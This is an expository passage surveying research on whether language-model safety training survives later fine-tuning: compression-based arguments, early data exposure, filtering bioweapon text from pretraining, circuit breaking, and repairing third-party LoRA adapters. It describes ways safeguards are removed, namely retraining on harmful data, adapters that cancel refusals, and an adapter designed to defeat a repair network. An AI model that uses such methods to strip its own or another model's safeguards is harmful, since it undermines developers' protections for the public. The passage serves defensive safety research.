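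*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason why the effects of late training might not last. It starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability $p$, a program can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.

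A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space by favoring the patterns in its largest dataset. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety data and $D_3$ a little new data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, adjusted so that they are comparable. As new data arrives, Ji and colleagues derive

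$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 million tokens of safety text, $k$ is 10,000, so the model's fit to the safety text would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

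Their experiments show a similar pattern. They trained models on positive film reviews, then on fewer negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews became negative faster. Likewise, models that had seen more safe conversations became unsafe faster when trained on unsafe ones. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

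Guo and colleagues' results don't follow this pattern. Their models trained on 10,000 safety examples ended up safer than those trained on 256. But Guo and colleagues used harmless data for the later training, while Ji and colleagues used data that directly opposed the earlier safety training.

The theorem also treats the model as trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Under the theorem, only the amount of safety data matters, so a developer could make safety last by adding more of it, and this would work equally well whether the data came early or late in training.

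### The same data at a different time

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tests whether timing makes a difference. Its models go through three stages:

1. A developer pretrains the model on web text, with or without some of the data from stage 2.
2. The developer post-trains it on a target dataset, of either music or instructions.
3. A customer fine-tunes it on a different subject, such as chemistry.

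The researchers pretrained the smaller models, which had 135 million weights, on about 10 billion tokens, and the larger ones, which had 1 billion weights, on about 20 billion tokens. The target dataset had at most 300 million tokens, and $\lambda$ is the share of it that the developer also puts into pretraining. The researchers measured the loss on the target data after stage 2 ($L_{\text{im}}$, for immediate) and again after stage 3 ($L_{\text{ret}}$, for retained).

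In the first experiment, post-training on music continued until the model stopped improving. This produced the delayed effect described earlier. $L_{\text{im}}$ was nearly the same for every $\lambda$, but models with more music in pretraining forgot less during the chemistry training. However, those models had also been trained on more music in total.

A second experiment removed that difference by using every music token exactly once. With 300 million tokens and $\lambda=0.25$, 75 million went into pretraining and 225 million into post-training. Moving music into pretraining made the model worse at music straight after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry training. The paper places the best split for retention between the two extremes, but also describes retention as improving consistently as $\lambda$ rises. On either description, retention was worse with all the music data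 in post-training than with some of it in pretraining.

The amount of music alone can't explain this result, since every model was trained on the same music. The result is some of the clearest evidence that early training can make what a model learns last longer.

The researchers explain it with a two-layer linear network. In such a network, the strength $s$ of a feature is the product of two weights, $s=ab$, and the gradients are

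$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both gradients are zero and the feature can never develop. Suppose music needs a special feature that web text never uses. A model pretrained only on web text doesn't have this feature, so post-training has to change features that music shares with other subjects. Chemistry training then changes those shared features again, and the model forgets some of what it learned about music. A model also pretrained on music can already have the special feature. Chemistry text doesn't activate that feature, so chemistry training doesn't change it.

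A real network's weights are rarely exactly zero, so post-training can probably build some new features. But results from a public 7-billion-weight model were consistent with the theory. Researchers trained the model on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 earlier post-training examples. Among examples that the post-trained model had predicted equally well, it forgot those already familiar to its base model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones.

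The earlier advice to add specialist text as early in training as possible comes from related experiments on models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 200 billion tokens. Repeating a small specialist dataset throughout pretraining improved the final model's grasp of that subject and reduced its loss of general knowledge. With smaller specialist datasets, adding the text later in pretraining worked better. The experiments ended with fine-tuning on the same subject, so they don't show whether the specialist knowledge would survive training on something else.

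### From music to safety

Applying these results to safety requires an inference, because the main experiments used music, chemistry and instructions, and measured prediction loss instead of behavior. Instructions are the closest of these to safety training, and the evidence there is mixed. Early exposure helped models with 135 million weights retain instructions. At 1 billion weights, it made no noticeable difference with the same instruction dataset, but it did help with a more modern collection that included some safety examples. The researchers measured loss on that whole collection, so the results don't show whether refusals lasted longer.

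The theory might also fit values better than refusals. The fragile part of a refusal seems to be the link from the model's representation of harm to the first words of its answer. Nearly any fine-tuning on questions and answers changes how answers begin, so it affects this link, whereas it could leave a special music feature unchanged. In the chemistry test by Minder and colleagues, an early start gave a lasting lead on values but not on refusals, which fits this account.

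Other changes to post-training can also help. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced later forgetting in both the smaller and larger models. Replaying a little general text helped the smaller model but had little effect on retention in the larger one. Post-training with LoRA generally gave a worse balance between old and new abilities than post-training all the weights, though the paper tested this only on the smaller model. An adapter may therefore protect a model's earlier abilities when it is added, but later training may erase what the adapter itself learned more easily.

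All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning in the last stage. Installed safety may be less likely to survive reinforcement learning, since OpenAI found that reinforcement learning changed behavior more than the company's alignment documents did.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Safety is much harder to preserve when someone deliberately tries to remove it, because that person can choose the data and keep training. A developer can prepare for this by giving the model little dangerous knowledge to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons.

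The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent such documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

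The researchers measured knowledge with a public test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

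The comparison included circuit breaking, which adds LoRA adapters late in training and trains them to scramble a model's activations on dangerous text. Before any further training, it was about as effective as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same articles.

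The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what the best post-training methods had withstood. But it is less than 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, and they acknowledge that anyone able to do this much training could do more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since the biology test and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

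Filtering can't stop a model from using information someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, as they would if a search tool had found the text. Circuit breaking prevented such answers, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood both retraining and supplied information.

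This weakness can be useful in a service the developer controls. The developer could give the filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when the user is trusted.

Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. A model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any part of its training data, but only a few documents could teach it a particular laboratory technique. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering out harmful text didn't consistently make refusals harder to remove. Safety Reflection Pretraining likewise gave little protection once the developer no longer controlled the fine-tuning.

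They also tried replacing correct biology with false information late in pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and sometimes raised the model's test score. They suspect the false documents taught the model enough about the style of biology to guess better.

### Components that someone can detach

Anyone who has the weights can run the backbone without an attached safety component, however robust that component is. Merging an adapter into the backbone prevents this, but later training can still change the merged weights. Detachment helps the developer with SGTM and REX, because the removable part holds the dangerous knowledge.

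For a service whose operator controls all the software, the main concern is accidental loss of safety. A separate monitor has an advantage here because fine-tuning the backbone doesn't change the monitor's weights. A probe may need refitting, but if the model still represents harm after its refusals weaken, as the results of Guo and colleagues suggest, the probe should still have something to detect. A filter that reads only text doesn't depend on the backbone's activations.

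### Adapters from other publishers

Many people specialize a model by downloading an adapter that somebody else has trained on medicine, law or finance. If the model also has a safety adapter, the two add their effects in each layer:

$$h=W_0x+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}\,x+\Delta W_{\text{domain}}\,x.$$

Suppose the model refuses when the activation along some direction exceeds 2. For a harmful request, the safety adapter adds 3 and the medical adapter subtracts 2. The total is 1, so the model complies, even though it refused when the developer tested it with the safety adapter alone. The medical adapter also changes the inputs to later layers, so the developer can't predict the combined behavior by adding up results from separate tests.

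In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models with such adapters comply with harmful requests. Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion weights, attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time with an ordinary domain adapter and 1.4% of the time with adapters trained on the same subjects plus safety data. These base models had never learned to refuse, so the ordinary adapters had no refusals to destroy. But attacks also succeeded 54% of the time when the researchers added domain adapters to instruction-tuned models, which normally refuse most harmful requests.

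A person who downloads an adapter usually has neither its training data nor a good set of safety examples. Arazzi and colleagues therefore built NeWTral, a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and produces safer weights. They trained it on pairs of adapters that differed only in whether their training had included safety data. NeWTral combines two networks, one that makes small changes and one that makes large ones:

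$$W_{\text{new}}=(1-g)\,W_{\text{small}}+g\,W_{\text{large}}.$$

A third network chooses $g$ for each matrix from simple statistics of that matrix's weights. Small changes preserved the adapter's expertise but left many attacks successful. Large changes generally stopped more attacks, but they made adapters for different subjects almost identical and erased much of what the adapters had learned.

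The combination reduced attack success from about 70% to 13%. Its answers to harmless questions stayed about 88% similar to those of the original adapters. The repair lowered the accuracy of these answers by 3.7 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 2.8 points lost by adapters trained with safety data from the start.

Simpler methods apply one fixed correction to every adapter, and the two that Arazzi and colleagues tested on instruction-tuned models reduced attack success from 54% to only 47% and 44%. To explain this, they compared the changes that safety data had made to adapters for different subjects. The average cosine similarity was only 0.028, so the correction for a medical adapter is a poor guide to what a legal one needs. But two training runs on the same subject might also produce quite different changes, so some of this variation may be unrelated to the subject.

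NeWTral did less well on adapters from outside the researchers' own collection. The researchers tested it on 14 adapters from a public website, including several built to remove refusals. The share of harmful and coherent answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and 12 of the 14 adapters improved. The share of garbled answers hardly changed, so the improvement came from refusals rather than damage to the model.

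A publisher with a copy of NeWTral could design an adapter to defeat it. In a test, an adapter designed this way still answered 85% of harmful questions after repair, compared with 2.5% when it hadn't been designed to resist repair. NeWTral can therefore correct a careless publisher's adapter, but it can't make a hostile publisher's adapter safe to use. Each base model also needs its own version of NeWTral, trained on new pairs of adapters.
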